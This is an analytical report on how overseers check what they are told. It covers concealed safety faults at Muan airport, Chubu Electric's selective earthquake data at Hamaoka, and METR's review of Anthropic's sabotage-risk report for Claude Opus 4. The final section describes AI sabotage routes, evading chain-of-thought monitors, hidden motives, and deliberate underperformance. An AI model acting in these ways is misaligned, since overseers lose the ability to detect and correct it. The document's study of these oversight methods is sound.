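The ministry later investigated its own handling of the embankment, and 하's *국토부 보고서 입수…"전 과정이 기준 미달"* reported the results. In the 1999 design report, the designers promised a breakable support, but the drawings showed two rows of concrete. The ministry's regional aviation office assessed the design without noticing the contradiction, and the people who built the structure and supervised the work missed it too. Any of them could have found it by comparing the report with the drawings.

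The embankment was built because the ministry wanted to save money on earthworks. A localizer has to stand higher than the runway for its signal to travel well. FlightGlobal, citing the state audit, reported that Muan's runway slopes at 0.2% for most of its length but at 1% over the last 265 m at each end. A 1% slope over that distance lowers the ground by 2.65 m. The builders raised the localizers on reinforced-concrete berms, one 1.73 m high and the other 2.46 m, and the aircraft hit the taller one. In Asia Today's *감사원 “국내 공항 8곳, 로컬라이저 잘못 설치”*, an audit official said that such foundations also had to withstand typhoons. This gave the engineers a reason to make them solid, even though they were required to be breakable.

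In June 2003 the ministry had the concrete embankment installed without any review of whether it would break, according to SBS's *감사원 "무안공항, 제대로 된 검토 없이 콘크리트 보강"…국토부·공항공사 5명 징계 요구*. KAC asked for a correction in 2007, the year the airport opened, but nobody made one.

The ministry then repeatedly approved the structure as breakable when it certified and inspected the airport. News reports differ over how dishonest this was. Eom and Shin wrote in *South Korea's Jeju Air crash tied to cost cut, audit finds* that officials falsified documents between 2008 and 2024. Asia Business Daily's *BAI Finds "Structural Safety Deficiencies in Muan Airport Berms"* described wrong approvals, which continued for up to 22 years across the airports concerned. An official who copies an earlier approval in good faith leaves much the same paperwork as one who knows it is false. Either way, the safety assessment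 relied on the statement that the support was breakable, and anyone who had examined the concrete could have corrected it. Inspectors visited the site at least four times after the localizer was installed, and none objected to the concrete.

Two other decisions made the fault harder to find. In 2009 the ministry produced a manual on breakable structures, based on international standards, but withdrew it three years later. Eom and Shin reported that in 2013 the ministry reduced the official size of the safety area and left the embankment in place.

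The best chance to fix the problem came in 2020, when KAC commissioned a renovation of the localizer. KAC staff wrote into the contract that the designers should consider how to make the foundation breakable. The designers delivered plans that left this out, and the same KAC staff accepted them. In 2022 the regional aviation office approved the project. Before allowing the new localizer into use, its officials tested the radio signal but did not check whether the structure met the safety standard.

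The builders ended up adding concrete to the embankment. In November 2023 the contractor and the supervising firm asked to thicken the surrounding wall by 40 cm to make the work easier, and two KAC managers agreed orally. By February 2024 the embankment had a new concrete slab on top, 42 m long, 3.4 m wide and 30 cm thick. Auditors later attributed some of this to how KAC awarded the contract. Its communications department ran the tender, the bidders held telecommunications licences, and everyone treated the foundation as secondary work.

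KAC noted in its May 2024 operating manual that the safety area was 38 m shorter than the recommended 240 m in one direction and 41 m shorter in the other, and it planned to consider changes when the airport expanded. But the hazard sounds much less urgent when described as a shortfall against a recommended length than as a block of concrete in the path of an overrunning aircraft.

The ministry was able to lengthen the safety area at the northern end of the runway, the opposite end from the one Flight 2216 ran off. During works to extend the runway, it closed 300 m at the northern end and turned that section into a safety area (The Korea Times, 2025).

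### The ministry's defence and its reversal

The ministry first defended the embankment the day after the crash. On 30 and 31 December 2024, its officials sent 479 journalists two statements under a headline saying the localizer complied with the relevant rules. Police later found that the first statement left out the requirement for breakable equipment. The second cited other provisions but again left out the rule for the 240 m zone.

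Police obtained testimony that someone had objected at an internal ministry meeting, saying the localizer had to be breakable even outside the safety area. Others in the ministry advised caution about issuing the statement, according to *불리한 규정 빼고 “규정 맞다”…무안공항 참사 국토부 7명 송치* (임, 2026). About a week later, KAC received an internal ministry document about the concrete. It contained a proposal to look for a reason why the concrete had been unavoidable and, failing that, to admit the breach at a suitable time.

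Outsiders had trouble checking the ministry's position. The Korea Times reported in *Airports Corp. denies Assembly's request for Muan Airport localizer data* (2025) that KAC refused to give its design documents for the renovation to the National Assembly.

On 14 January 2025, the transport minister, Park Sang-woo, told a parliamentary committee that putting a concrete mound there was wrong whether or not it was inside the safety area, according to Asia Business Daily's *Park Sang-woo*. This was a statement about safety, and the ministry did not concede the legal point until January 2026. It then acknowledged to a member of the Assembly, Kim Eun-hye, that the localizer had not met the operating standard and that the 2020 renovation should have made it breakable. 권's *“무안 공항 둔덕 없었으면 전원 생존” 항철위 조사 결과* described this as the government's first admission of the kind. The ministry's investigators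 went further and concluded that the structure had failed both the building and the operating standards from the start, but said they could not establish in detail how this had happened.

The ministry changed its answer because it applied a rule that it had learned of no later than nine days after the crash. Nobody had moved the embankment or measured it differently in the meantime.

In August 2026 police referred seven ministry officials to prosecutors on suspicion of producing false official documents. The police believe that the ministry concealed the problem in an organised way, and that the officials had read the unfavourable rules and left them out on purpose. But the police found no message or recording in which anyone ordered the omission of a rule, and no sign that the minister or vice-minister had been involved in the statements. If the officials instead sincerely preferred one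 reading of an ambiguous standard, they made a mistake about the law. Prosecutors had yet to decide whether to bring charges.

### Inspections at other airports

After the crash the ministry inspected 15 airports and announced in January 2025 that localizers at seven of them needed improvement, DW reported. A month later the Korea Federation of Pilots' Unions complained that the structures were still standing and demanded their immediate removal.

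The Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, repeated the exercise between May and July 2025 and published its results in March 2026. It found that 14 localizer foundations at eight airports would not break easily. The one at Jeju was 5.1 m high, about twice the height of the embankment at Muan. It also found that on 16 runways at nine airports, including Muan, the ministry had either shortened the safety area or failed to extend it to the localizer.

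The auditors also checked the proposed repairs. The ministry had left a light steel structure at Yeosu off its list of improvements without asking an expert, and it planned to replace seven foundations at five airports, including Muan, with light steel supports. The Yeosu structure failed ICAO's criteria in an engineering analysis that the auditors commissioned. In the simulation, steel members pierced the aircraft and injured passengers. The planned replacements also failed to meet the criteria. An audit official said that the ministry had since chosen a different design. Without the analysis, the ministry might have replaced the foundations with supports that it also wrongly believed to be breakable.

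A further audit of military airfields found localizers on reinforced concrete at five air force bases, according to 서울신문's *공군 활주로에도 ‘콘크리트 둔덕’ 있었다* (2026). The ministry's original inspection had covered only civilian airports, so its list was not a count for the whole country.

The auditors also reassessed the danger from birds at Muan. Airport operators had based their risk scores on birds that staff caught or chased off inside the airport, or that struck aircraft. An environmental survey had counted 35,000 Baikal teal around Muan, but the operators' risk score for the species was zero because none had appeared in those records. When the auditors added data on birds in the surrounding area, they classed 27 species as likely to collide with aircraft, including the Baikal teal. The accident investigators had already identified feathers and blood from flight 2216's engines as Baikal teal.

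Replacing the faulty foundations has taken much longer than finding them. The ministry had promised to finish the work in 2025. *무안 참사 후속 안전대책 지연…김원준 공항공사 사장 "속도낼 것"* (정, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a member of the Assembly told KAC's president that it was still under way and more than a year late. Muan itself will stay closed until KAC has repaired the runway and the ministry has dealt with the localizer, probably in the second half of 2027.

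### How much the embankment contributed

In March 2025 the accident investigators commissioned the Computational Structural Engineering Institute of Korea to simulate the crash. The engineers concluded that the belly landing itself would not have caused serious injuries. OhmyNews' *"12.29 참사, 콘크리트 둔덕 없었으면 전원 생존 가능" 시뮬레이션 나왔다* quotes their finding that on flat ground without obstacles, the aircraft would have slid for about 770 m and stopped 630 m past where the embankment stood. If the localizer had stood on a breakable support, the aircraft would have gone through the airport's outer barrier, also without serious injuries.

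The 770 m figure also has to be given with its starting point. 세계일보's *제주항공기 참사, 둔덕 없었으면 전원 생존* reported it as the distance the aircraft would have slid after its belly landing. But AeroInside's *Jeju B738 at Muan on Dec 29th 2024, gear up landing* reports that the aircraft touched down about 1,200 m along a 2,800 m runway, so a 770 m slide from there would have ended on the runway.

The simulation also suggests that the concrete did far more harm than the missing 36 m of safety area. If the aircraft needed another 630 m to stop and slowed at a steady rate, its speed after 36 m would have been √(1 − 36/630), or about 97%, of its speed at the embankment. Financial News (2026) reported the investigators' estimate that it was moving at 280 km/h just before the collision. If the ministry had moved the same embankment 36 m further away, to the end of the recommended area, the aircraft would therefore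 have hit it at about 272 km/h, with much the same result.

The simulation warrants caution because it is a commissioned study, not the investigators' final finding, and because Kim Eun-hye, who made the results public, did not release the full report. The victims' families objected that the ministry had awarded the work without open competition when the investigators were part of the ministry, and that the results had stayed hidden. Their complaint about independence is fair, though a ministry that wanted to protect itself would have been unlikely to choose this conclusion.

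Even if the simulation is right, it explains why so many people died, not why the aircraft landed as it did. Eom and Shin wrote that the audit had tied the disaster to cost-cutting. That may explain the embankment, but it leaves out the birds, the landing gear and the decisions in the cockpit. The preliminary report does not explain why the wheels were up, and the recorders did not capture the last four minutes of the flight. By August 2026 police had placed 74 people under investigation and were still waiting for the accident investigators' findings on technical questions. The families were asking the accident investigators to report on possible faults in the aircraft, Jeju Air's maintenance and operations, and any errors by the pilots.

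## Hamaoka: earthquake data selected by the plant's operator

Chubu Electric Power showed Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) genuine earthquake simulations, but its staff had picked them from hundreds or thousands because they gave convenient results. The company said it had chosen them by a neutral rule. NRA experts studied the results for eight years and accepted them in 2023.

Hamaoka, Chubu's only nuclear plant, stands on the coast about 200 km west of Tokyo, in an area where a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough could strike. Chubu shut down the plant's reactors at the government's request after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. In February 2014 it applied to the NRA to restart unit 4, and in June 2015 it applied to restart unit 3. Kim reports in *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report* that Chubu estimated a restart would save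 it about 260 billion yen a year in power purchases.

### How engineers set a design earthquake

A nuclear plant has to withstand the strongest shaking its site could plausibly experience, which engineers call the design basis ground motion. They usually quote its peak acceleration in gal. One gal is 1 cm/s², so a peak of 1,200 gal is about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity (about 981 gal).

The harm a motion does depends on the periods of its shaking as well as its peak. Every pipe and building has a natural period, the time it takes to sway back and forth once, and shaking at that period does it the most harm. Engineers therefore plot a response spectrum, a curve that shows how strongly simple structures with different natural periods would respond to the motion.

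*Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (2026), by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a group critical of nuclear power, describes two common ways to calculate ground motion. Engineers can treat the earthquake as a single point and use a formula fitted to past records to calculate the spectrum from the earthquake's size and distance. Or they can model the fault as a surface and simulate how it breaks. Chubu's fault simulations built each large earthquake out of many small ones. Nobody knows exactly how a fault will break, so the program filled in the details with random numbers, and each run produced a different motion for the same earthquake.

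Chubu needed one motion to represent each earthquake. At a hearing in January 2019, it told the NRA that it ran 20 simulations with different random numbers, averaged their spectra and took the motion closest to the average. It submitted 225 representative motions, covering different faults, assumptions about each fault and points where the break might start. CNIC considers this rule too crude for a nuclear plant. Even if Chubu had followed it, roughly half of the simulated motions would have been stronger than the one it used.

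The design motion that the NRA accepted for the ground around units 1 to 4 is a set of 25 motions. Chubu's slides on the Hamaoka design motion (2024) list their peaks. The formula produced one motion of 1,200 gal, the fault simulations produced 23 motions of up to 1,173 gal, and the last motion, for earthquakes without an identified fault, reached 1,034 gal. The headline figure of 1,200 gal therefore came from the formula rather than from the simulations that Chubu's staff had picked. But the strongest simulation was only 27 gal lower, so increasing it by more than about 2.3% would have raised the headline figure. Around unit 5, where soft ground amplifies the waves, a fault simulation produced the highest peak, 2,094 gal. Chubu had not yet applied to restart that reactor.

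### What Chubu's staff did

Chubu's 31 March 2026 report to its regulators gives the fullest account of the selection. From about 2012 at the latest, staff had a contractor produce many sets of 20 simulations for one earthquake. Each set had its own motion closest to the average, and staff chose the set they preferred. The number of sets ranged from 5 to 300 and was often 100. Chubu confirmed this practice in at least 105 of the 225 cases.

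In May 2018 the NRA told Chubu to include an earthquake on the A-17 fault, close to the western side of the site, and to assume that nearby earthquakes could start at a shallower depth. Chubu changed the depth from 8 km to 5 km, which made the conditions harsher, and had to repeat its calculations. Staff later told investigators that when none of the sets gave a suitable representative, they copied every motion into a spreadsheet, which meant 2,000 motions for 100 sets. They kept the motions that stayed within the design spectrum from the formula, plotted them and picked one. Then they picked 19 others that made it look closest to the average.

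Staff did much the same for earthquakes in which a break along the plate boundary spreads to a nearby fault. Those motions were so strong that staff allowed them to exceed the design spectrum slightly, for instance by 10%. Before settling on a motion, they checked it with the colleagues responsible for making the plant's equipment and buildings earthquake-resistant. This gave those colleagues a say in choosing the design motion, which they should have received as a fixed requirement.

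CNIC had guessed that the aim was to keep the A-17 results from going far above 1,200 gal. Chubu's description of the spreadsheet fits that guess well, because staff used the design spectrum as the filter.

Staff remembered building a set around a chosen motion in 80 cases, but the contractor's reports confirmed only three. In another 77 cases, Chubu could not tell from the records what its staff had done. In the remaining 40, it had matched the choice to a related case. An outside panel of lawyers later found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 cases, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

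### How honest simulations give a low answer

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a contractor runs 15 simulations of one earthquake, in three sets of five, and records only the peak of each.

| Set | Peaks (gal) | Average | Closest to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 880, 950, 1,010, 1,060, 1,150 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| B | 900, 980, 1,040, 1,110, 1,170 | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| C | 790, 860, 905, 955, 1,015 | 905 | 905 |
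| Rebuilt from A, B and C | 790, 860, 880, 900, 905 | 867 | 860 |

The average of all 15 peaks is 985 gal. An operator who submits only set C reports 905, and one who builds a new set from the low results reports 860. Every peak in the table came from a real simulation, and in every row a reviewer who calculates the average will find that the operator correctly chose the motion closest to it.

The average of a set of 20 varies less, but an operator with 100 sets can still lower it considerably by choosing among them. Suppose the peaks vary around 1,000 gal with a standard deviation of 200 gal. The averages of sets of 20 then have a standard deviation of 200/√20, or about 45 gal, so the average of one set chosen at random is unlikely to be far from 1,000. But the lowest of 100 averages will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations below that, or roughly 888 gal. With 300 sets, the lowest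 would be around 871 gal.

Building a set allows a much larger reduction. Among 2,000 simulations from the same distribution, about 130 would have peaks of 700 gal or less, and about 270 would have peaks between 600 and 800 gal. The operator could easily pick one near 700 gal and add 19 others that average 700.

Chubu's staff had less freedom than this, because real ground motion has three directions and a range of periods, and a motion that is weak at one period may be strong at another. The actual effect on the results is unknown, since Chubu said in its March 2026 report that it had not established what a proper selection would have produced. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Tetsuya Toyoda, the head of Chubu's nuclear division, thought staff had probably meant to make the shaking look smaller.

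### Why the reviewers missed it

Chubu's report lists 21 hearings between July 2015 and September 2023 that dealt with the ground motion. The minutes of the last one, the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性に係る審査会合 第1191回 議事録* (2023), name one commissioner and seven officials for the regulator. Chubu sent at least 12 people, ten of them from the department that had picked the motions.

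The NRA's reviewers were competent and willing to challenge Chubu. They made it add a fault it had wanted to leave out and assume a shallower depth. A specialist could raise these geological questions after reading the submission. But to learn that the 20 curves on a graph came from a pool of 2,000, the reviewers needed to know what the company had left out. Koshun Yamaoka, the NRA commissioner in charge of earthquake reviews, said after the admission that Chubu had manipulated diagrams to make its data look plausible.

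Chubu left out inconvenient results, as did the explosives store's owner with three surveys. Unlike the owner, Chubu also gave a false account of how it had selected its data.

The reviewers could have asked for the contractor's reports, which recorded how many sets the contractor had run and, in a few cases, that it had swapped motions within a set. The reports did not contain the results for the motions Chubu had rejected, so comparing them with the chosen ones would also have required the contractor's files. CNIC argues that the NRA should at least have checked the background data and how Chubu had produced it.

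That is a fair criticism, though nobody could check everything in an application this large. For unit 4 alone, Chubu later counted about 44,000 pages of review documents and 78,000 pages of supporting evidence. But the ground motion was an obvious thing to check, because the earthquake resistance of the whole plant depends on it. The NRA could have examined the contractor's reports for a few of the 225 cases, and a random sample would have had a good chance of including one in which the contractor had recorded many sets.

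Chubu's own checks were weak too. The company had no detailed written plan for setting the ground motion, and staff gave the contractor instructions in meetings and emails. A few people in the department reviewed the choice of motions without writing down their reasons. Quality staff checked that the submission matched the supporting evidence, and from June 2018 an expert from outside the earthquake team checked that the necessary evidence was there. Hiroshi Yamagata, a safety engineer at Nagaoka University of Technology, suggested in The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026) that few people at the company could oversee such specialised work.

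In a document for a July 2021 hearing, Chubu told the NRA that it had rechecked its earlier results and corrected some errors. A reviewer could reasonably have taken this as a sign of care and honesty, but the errors were ordinary mistakes and did not concern how staff picked ground motions.

### The whistleblower and the original records

Some people inside Chubu objected long before the regulator knew. In August 2018, someone in the nuclear civil engineering department pointed out that the review documents did not explain how staff chose the representative motion. Others later questioned the practice of building sets and said the documents should describe what staff actually did, but nobody changed the documents. Senior managers dismissed further warnings from whistleblowers in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

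In February 2025 a whistleblower went to the NRA. The Japan News' *Japan’s Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026) reports that the information came through the official whistleblower protection system and that NRA officials interviewed the person. The officials contacted Chubu in May and held four meetings with the company by the end of October. After the first meeting, Chubu's president heard that the company could answer the questions on technical grounds, but nobody told him that misconduct was suspected.

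At the fourth meeting, on 30 October, the officials asked to see the original contracts and contractor's reports. Less than four weeks later, the civil engineering department told Chubu's compliance office that one of the reports showed that the set had been chosen from many, and that the department had no reasonable explanation to give the NRA. Chubu admitted the practice to the NRA on 18 December and to the public on 5 January 2026.

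The whistleblower gave the NRA a reason to doubt one particular statement, and the contractor's reports showed that it was false. The NRA found this without recalculating anything. Without the whistleblower, officials would have had little reason to ask for those reports after accepting the result in 2023. But the correction came more than six years after the first objection inside the company. A regulator that waits for someone to come forward cannot control whether or when anyone does. Reviewers can instead interview staff themselves, as some have done at AI companies.

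The NRA stopped its review in December 2025. Its chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said the review would have to start from scratch or end in rejection, even for data the NRA had already approved, according to Associated Press' *Japan’s nuclear watchdog halts plant’s reactor safety screening over falsified data* (2026). On 14 January the NRA formally ordered Chubu to report the facts by 31 March and decided to inspect the company.

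### Changes to the data during the investigation

The inspection produced more serious findings on 1 July 2026. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) reports that in 69 of the 225 cases, Chubu's staff kept manipulating data after the NRA's questioning began in May 2025. The inspectors also found almost no records from when the company set the ground motion.

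Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) reports that in those 69 cases, staff had gone back to collect and rewrite data connected with the selection. Yamanaka suspected a cover-up and said, "I feel there was malicious intent." The NRA also found that Chubu had asked a contractor to pick favourable data from more than 1,000 results, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

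A check against original records requires records from before anyone knew about the check. An inspector who saw only Chubu's revised files might have found them consistent. Copies held by the contractor are better evidence, because the operator cannot alter them without help. The NRA could have reduced this risk by demanding the files at the first meeting, although it would have needed to know which files to demand.

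### What a recalculation would have needed

The NRA could in principle have repeated the calculation if it had Chubu's model of each fault, Chubu's data on the ground beneath the plant and a program that could run the simulations. It would also have needed random numbers. Reusing Chubu's would have been the obvious choice but a mistake, because a perfect recalculation would have reproduced all 20 curves and confirmed that the representative was closest to their average, without revealing that staff had picked the set.

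Using new random numbers would have made the recalculation independent of Chubu's choice. In the invented example, where the true average is 1,000 gal, 400 new simulations would estimate that average to within about 10 gal. The operator's figure of 888 gal would then look suspicious, because an honestly chosen set would give a representative that low only about once in 100 attempts.

Repeating the test on several earthquakes would soon show whether Chubu chose its representatives honestly. An honest operator's representatives should fall above the recalculated average about as often as below it. The probability that the representatives for 20 unrelated earthquakes would all fall below it by luck is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. Many of the 225 Hamaoka cases share a fault or a set of random numbers, so a reviewer would have to choose carefully to get unrelated ones. The test would work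 even if Chubu had destroyed every motion it rejected.

A regulator could also easily prevent the problem by supplying the random numbers before the operator runs anything. The operator could still misreport its results, but it could no longer search for a convenient set of numbers, and anyone with the same program could check its work.

### The panel's report and the end of the application

Chubu's outside panel reported in September 2026 that senior managers had made an early restart a key target and had harshly reprimanded the permit team over delays, which may have pushed staff into wrongdoing. The panel did not directly link the president, Kingo Hayashi, or the chairman, Satoru Katsuno, to the manipulation, but both resigned, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear* (2026). Jiji Press reported that the panel also described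 a private theory of justification within the company that staff used to dismiss any objection that stood in the way of an early restart.

The NRA had planned to read the panel's report before deciding whether to reject the reactors, but Chubu withdrew its applications on 25 September. According to the NRA, no operator had previously withdrawn an application because of its own misconduct. Chubu intends to apply again. An NRA official told Jiji Press that the contents of the old applications could not be trusted and that a new review would start from the beginning.

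On 26 November Chubu gave the industry minister an improvement plan and announced action against seven former executives, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). It asked Katsuno, who was president at the time of the misconduct, to return half of six months' pay. A former head of the nuclear civil engineering department has to return half of two years' salary. Chubu did not punish Hayashi, because it had not confirmed that he was directly involved.

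### Checks on other data

Chubu has also searched the rest of its unit 4 application for similar problems. Staff compared the review documents with the technical reports behind them, and looked in those reports for signs that the company had told a contractor to use a doubtful method. By March 2026 they had found no other cases, but they had postponed checking the ground-motion calculations, and a second group had not yet repeated the comparison. The company under suspicion did this search itself, mostly by comparing documents with other documents, and it acknowledged that it could not detect misconduct that had left no trace in the reports.

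Nuclear Engineering International reported that the NRA said in January 2026 it planned to urge power companies to prepare appropriate documents for its reviews of other plants. Whether this helps depends on what the documents contain, because Chubu's submissions already looked proper, and better-prepared ones would not have exposed the company's selection of data. The NRA would learn more from a list of every run, with its random numbers and the results the company rejected, if NRA staff then tested a few of the runs.

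By September 2026, 15 Japanese reactors had restarted since Fukushima, and 17, including the two at Hamaoka, were at some stage of the restart process. The misconduct at Chubu shows that an operator could select its data through 21 hearings without the reviewers noticing, but it is not evidence that other operators did so.

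## Anthropic's 2025 risk report: checking a developer's answers by questionnaire and interview

In October 2025 Anthropic published an argument that its AI model Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed it. METR had not watched Anthropic train the model, so it listed the facts it was relying on and asked the company to confirm each one. At least one of Anthropic's answers was doubtful, and the company discovered this only because METR asked a follow-up question.

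### The argument about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning that a model acts on its own, against its developer's wishes, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this might happen, such as a model hiding security holes in Anthropic's code or corrupting the data used to train its successors. Anthropic judged the overall risk very low but not completely negligible. It gave no probability because it did not think anyone understood the nine routes well enough to agree on a figure.

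Much of the argument depends on three claims. Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or evidence of its actions on complex tasks. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

The second claim relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. A person or another model can check this text for bad intentions. In one test, researchers gave Opus 4 an ordinary task and a harmful side task, while a second model monitored it for anything suspicious. When the monitor could read the chain of thought, Opus 4 never completed the side task undetected, because it kept mentioning the task in its reasoning even after being told not to. With the written reasoning switched off, it succeeded 17%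 of the time.

That result is reassuring only if the chain of thought is a fair guide to what the model is doing. Models are trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a program or another model) scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader also penalises chains of thought that sound dishonest, the model may learn to leave such thoughts out while still acting on them. An outsider can't easily tell from the finished model whether Opus 4's chain of thought was graded this way during training.

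The exercise was also a rehearsal for a future requirement. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explained in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's own policy will require an argument of this kind once a model passes a capability threshold that Opus 4 had not reached. Opus 4 was already on sale and no release depended on METR's conclusions, so Anthropic had less reason to slant its answers than a company waiting for approval would have.

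### The assurance checklist

METR's questionnaire, which it called an assurance checklist, listed ten assumptions. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces all ten. The table groups related assumptions.

| What METR asked Anthropic to confirm | Likely consequence if it was false |
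|---|---|
| No training had quietly reduced the model's abilities in autonomous work or AI research | Tests would understate those abilities |
| The model had no surprising features unknown to METR, such as learning while in use or notes shared between copies | METR would be assessing a weaker system than the real one |
| The model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between the words it wrote | It could plan without writing the plan down |
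| There was no known reason for the chain of thought to look misleadingly clear or innocent | Reading it would give false reassurance |
| Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform during training, and monitoring that should have caught this was running | Low scores might mean that the model was holding back |
| There was no known reason to find the test results especially misleading, and Anthropic had withheld nothing essential | METR's conclusions would lack important evidence |
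| METR's access, including the raw chain of thought, was good enough to get nearly the best performance Anthropic had seen | METR's own tests would understate the model's abilities |

The item about the chain of thought had four parts. In one, Anthropic was asked to confirm that the model's reasoning had never directly received a negative score for containing thoughts about deception, cheating or other misconduct.

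Several of the assumptions contain the word "known", which makes them easier to confirm, because a company that has never looked for a problem can truthfully answer that it knows of none. The item on deliberate underperformance is better designed, because it also covers whether anyone was running the monitoring that would have detected it.

METR had first used such a checklist earlier that summer, while evaluating OpenAI's model GPT-5. In the system card released with the model in August 2025, OpenAI summarised its answers under three broad assumptions. It asserted, among other things, that no direct training pressure had pushed GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning, and that the abilities METR had measured matched the trend expected from the scale of training. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers had made it more confident that its measurements were not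 misleading.

METR redacted the checklist's exact wording from its GPT-5 report, according to a comment by Lucas Sato on METR's behalf. In Anthropic's case, METR published the questions but not the answers. The public cannot read a full question next to its full answer in either case.

### Written answers, one interview and five requests

The review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the risk report with the sensitive passages left in. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It also received sample data from earlier tests, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and permission to talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about its tests of an early version of Opus 4.

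METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the checklist answers. A manager may find it harder to give a false answer when the engineers who know the truth can see it, and those engineers can correct honest mistakes.

After reading the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call on Slack for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed one person by the time it finished its review, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies between the checklist and what that person believed.

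A single interview is a weak test of a developer's answer. If one relevant employee in five knows something that contradicts the answer, one interview with a randomly chosen relevant employee has a 20% chance of reaching such a person, and ten interviews have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10). If only one in 50 knows, ten interviews have about an 18% chance. For specialised facts about training, a reviewer would do better to ask for the person who ran that part of it.

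The two checks on staff knowledge also interfere with each other, because showing the answers to more employees leaves fewer who can be interviewed without having seen them. Holding the interviews first would avoid this.

METR then asked for more detail on five subjects. The first was how accurately Anthropic's automated monitors caught bad behaviour by models inside the company. Anthropic supplied evidence, and its public report gives some figures, including an early test in which a monitor caught half of a set of simulated attacks while flagging about 0.1% of ordinary use. METR considered measuring the monitors' accuracy independently by testing them on its own collection of model misbehaviour. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, it dropped the idea because the behaviours in the collection did not closely match those the monitors were designed to detect.

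Another request concerned early versions of Opus 4 that sometimes role-played as a deceptive AI, probably because they had been trained on transcripts from Anthropic's published research on deception. Anthropic shared evidence about this too.

METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. That answer, as METR summarises it, is a little narrower than the question. A lack of formal reports also would not prove that nobody had complained. At Hamaoka, staff had objected for years to documents that misdescribed how the company chose its data.

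The remaining two requests were about training pressure on the chain of thought and about how much larger Opus 4's training was than its predecessor's.

### The answer that changed

Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. After METR asked how much pressure there had been, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that it may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report.

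In the final version, Anthropic acknowledged that training had probably discouraged both Opus 4 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. It attributed the mistake to "internal miscommunications" that became clear only when METR asked. Anthropic had no strict rule against this kind of training pressure, so whoever answered the checklist could not just check whether people had followed a policy.

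The correction is less informative than it could have been, because Anthropic gave METR further details but published no measure of how strong the pressure was. No one defined "negligible" either, so two honest people could have looked at the same training records and disagreed about the original answer.

Anthropic also disclosed the matter, in milder terms, in its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, writing that parts of the training process for earlier models "could in principle" have penalised some kinds of unwanted content in the reasoning. It added that this was not true of the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, though both had learned partly from reasoning text written by earlier models. Technical errors later exposed the reasoning of some newer Claude models to graders again, as *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts.

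METR still agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low despite the wrong answer about Opus 4, but the error weakened part of the argument. METR thought a model could learn through reinforcement learning to leave its motives out of its reasoning, without first working out in words that it should, and that this was more plausible if training had discouraged the model from mentioning them. The test with the harmful side task does not rule this out, because it covered complex tasks and leaving out a motive may be simple.

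Anthropic had some evidence to the contrary. While training Opus 4 to stop cheating on coding tasks, it compared how often an automated classifier flagged the model's reasoning and code comments with how often it flagged whole transcripts. If the model had been learning to hide its cheating, the flags on its reasoning should have fallen faster. The two rates fell together, but METR was not convinced, because it is unclear how fast each rate should fall in such a model.

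METR relied in the end on Opus 4's limited abilities and on experience with earlier models, neither of which will help much with a far more capable system. It also suggested that Anthropic state which pieces of evidence its conclusions depended on. With such a list, METR would have known which checklist answers to scrutinize most.

### An estimate that METR could not verify

The question about the size of Opus 4's training had a less satisfying outcome. Anthropic had estimated the growth in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation used in training with how efficiently the developer used it. If a developer trains a new model with three times as much computation as the last, and better methods make each unit of computation twice as effective, effective compute grows sixfold.

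Anthropic used its estimate to argue that Opus 4 was only a moderate step beyond Sonnet 3.7. People had used Sonnet 3.7 very widely and reported nothing resembling serious sabotage, and Opus 4 was more likely to behave similarly if the step was only moderate. The estimate also helps a reviewer judge whether a model is hiding its abilities, because a model much weaker than expected from its training is suspicious.

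Anthropic at first told METR a little about its method. It later explained how it had estimated the efficiency gains, and said whether Opus 4's final score on SWE-Bench, a software engineering test, fitted the trend from early in the model's reinforcement learning. METR reported that it could not directly verify the estimates.

A developer can use its own logs to calculate how much computation it used, but estimating the gain in efficiency takes some judgement. To measure that gain again, METR would probably have needed to train models with both the old and the new methods, or at least to examine Anthropic's records of such training.

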